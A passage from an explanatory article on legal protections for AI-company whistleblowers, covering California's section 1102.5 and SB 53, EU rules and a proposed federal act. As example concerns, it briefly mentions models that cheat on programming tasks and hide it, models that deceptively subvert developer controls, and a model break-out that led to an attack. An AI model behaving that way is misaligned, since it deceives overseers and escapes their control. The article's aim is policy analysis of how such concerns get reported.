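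Progress on the third demand, a culture of open criticism, is hard to measure. OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial", while Google didn't answer requests for comment. Some staff have since criticised their employers by name and stayed. Joshua Achiam, for example, objected publicly when OpenAI sent more than seven nonprofits broad subpoenas in autumn 2025 for information about their funding, their contacts with Musk and their discussions of a California AI bill. He remained at OpenAI into 2026, but he was a senior employee, and his experience may not reassure a junior engineer who has heard about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October.

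Finally, the letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI has published a Raising Concerns Policy that forbids retaliation and permits staff to report to government agencies. AIWI gives both April and October 2024 as the publication date, so it is unclear whether the policy came before or after the letter. The signatories wanted to be able to warn the public, and a right to report to the government falls short of that.

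Signing did not end the careers of the named signatories. Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, and AIWI records that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. All three are sought-after researchers, though, and six other signatories thought it safer to stay anonymous.

### What the law lets staff report

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing staff for reporting certain problems through certain channels. An employee who is punished anyway can usually seek compensation or reinstatement. According to LawAI, no general federal statute protects whistleblowers at private US companies, although some industries, such as railways and food, have their own statutes. Most people working on frontier models are in California, so that state's law is the most important.

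California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report their employer to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a law or regulation. They don't have to be right, but the conduct they suspect has to be illegal. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model could greatly help somebody make a bioweapon. If the company released the model without breaking any law, section 1102.5 would not protect a tester who warned the government.

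SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, partly fills that gap. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the law gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate. A company can't use a contract to stop them, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully block such a report.

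The threshold is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The danger must also be of a listed kind, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. A model that gave terrorists effective advice on conventional explosives would probably not qualify, no matter how many people it endangered.

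SB 53 may protect more people indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking the framework violates state law, as do some false statements about catastrophic risk. Under section 1102.5, any employee in California can report such a violation, even one whose job has nothing to do with risk. This helps more when the framework is specific. Staff can tell when a company has cut short a promised 30 days of testing, but they have very little to report if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

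OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice for complying with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks from their models. The code covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Kodama and Chen add that, from August 2026, the EU Whistleblowing Directive gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The directive would not protect most researchers in California.

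The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply nationwide. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), it would protect reports of illegal conduct and of failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Reports of such failures would be protected even if the danger was not catastrophic and the company had broken no law. The bill would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, which was Saunders's concern about GPT-4.

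Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary of the bill, says staff could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back and twice the pay they had lost. The bill would also make agreements that waive these rights unenforceable, and staff could take their claims to court instead of private arbitration.

Neither California's two laws nor that summary of the federal bill includes journalists among the people staff may tell. Yet in most of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, concerns reached the public mainly through the press. Even a much broader law of this kind would leave many of those sources relying on anonymity.

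### Three concerns put through the rules

An engineer in California who sees a model cheat on programming tasks and hide what it did has little protection for speaking up, because cheating by a model isn't illegal in itself. The engineer is better protected if the cheating points to a catastrophic danger or the company breaks a rule in dealing with it. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, including a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke deception. If the company failed to report such an incident, the engineer could report that failure.

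Whether staff can report a shortened test depends mostly on what the company has publicly promised. In 2025 critics said OpenAI had not run promised tests on fine-tuned versions of its newer models, and OpenAI then dropped the promise from its framework. If this happened today, staff in California could report the missing tests while the promise was in force, but after its removal they could probably do so only if the missing tests created a catastrophic danger. The EU code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release, far longer than the week OpenAI allowed for GPT-4o, but a recommendation is harder to enforce than a fixed minimum.

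A rushed launch is the hardest to report. If executives choose a date to beat a rival but complete every test they promised, they probably haven't broken any law, so an employee would need evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

The table gives a likely answer for each concern. It assumes that staff report to an authority named in the rules.

| Concern | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's special protection for risk staff | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
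|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model cheats and hides it | Only if the company breaks a law, such as a duty to report | If it points to a catastrophic danger or the company breaks SB 53 | If it points to a systemic risk, such as loss of control | If the company fails to respond to a substantial danger |
| The company shortens a test | If its framework promised more | If its framework promised more, or there is a catastrophic danger | Possibly, given the code's 20-day recommendation | If the company fails to respond to a substantial danger |
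| The company rushes a launch but runs every promised test | No | Only if there is a catastrophic danger | Only if there is a systemic risk | Only if the company fails to respond to a substantial danger |

Existing law therefore works best for an employee who can point to a broken promise. It offers much less to an employee worried about competitive pressure, because hurrying is usually legal. It probably would not have helped Kokotajlo either, since he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI publicly and had no particular violation to report.

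Sayidali and colleagues consider an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-out that led to the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. They say it is unclear whether current law would protect that person. An employee who did not work in risk management would have to identify a broken rule, while one who did would have to reasonably believe the danger was catastrophic. The actual attack might not have met that threshold.

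Staff whose reports do qualify can still find it difficult to prove retaliation, because companies seldom say that they dismissed someone for raising a concern. Sayidali and colleagues concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation in the case of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed OpenAI's adult mode. That uncertainty can discourage her former colleagues from raising concerns, even if her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

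### Where the laws stand in late 2026

Section 1102.5 and SB 53 are in force. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the EU code in August 2026, and the directive's protection for AI staff was due to start the same month.

The federal bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the committee responsible in favour of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to get the whistleblower bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut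 that a single senator can block.

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats then won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December that it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

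Congress could also weaken the protection that Californians already have. A package of bills that began as the Great American AI Act would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years and could be renewed. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the package, says federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Staff could then lose the ability to report a company's failure to follow its safety framework as a breach of state law. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so staff would keep much of this protection if the new rules made companies' safety plans equally binding.

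### Company policies and the trade-secret argument

A company can promise its staff more protection than the law requires. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared details of its policy, committed to publishing it, and said that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety concerns.

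OpenAI's policy, which the company expanded in January 2026, describes how to raise a concern, bans retaliation and states that employees can report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI still finds weaknesses, including that the ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. It is also unclear how independent the people who investigate complaints are of the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives, which matters most when a complaint is about an executive.

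SB 53 sets some minimum standards for large developers, whatever their own policies promise. Their anonymous internal reporting process must include monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, sent to the person who made the report. Companies must also tell employees who have special protection under SB 53 what their rights are.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Publicly disclosing a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

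These arguments are strong against protecting unlimited public disclosure, but much weaker against protecting confidential reports to a government office. Since 2016, US law has given people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. LawAI points out that this immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Extending it to confidential reports of serious dangers would let a tester show the government alarming results without revealing them to a competitor.

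The argument is even weaker as a reason to keep a whistleblowing policy private. Such a policy covers whom to contact and what protection to expect, and that information is of little use to a rival. Yet when AIWI campaigned in 2025 for AI companies to publish their policies, one company, which The Information doesn't name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.
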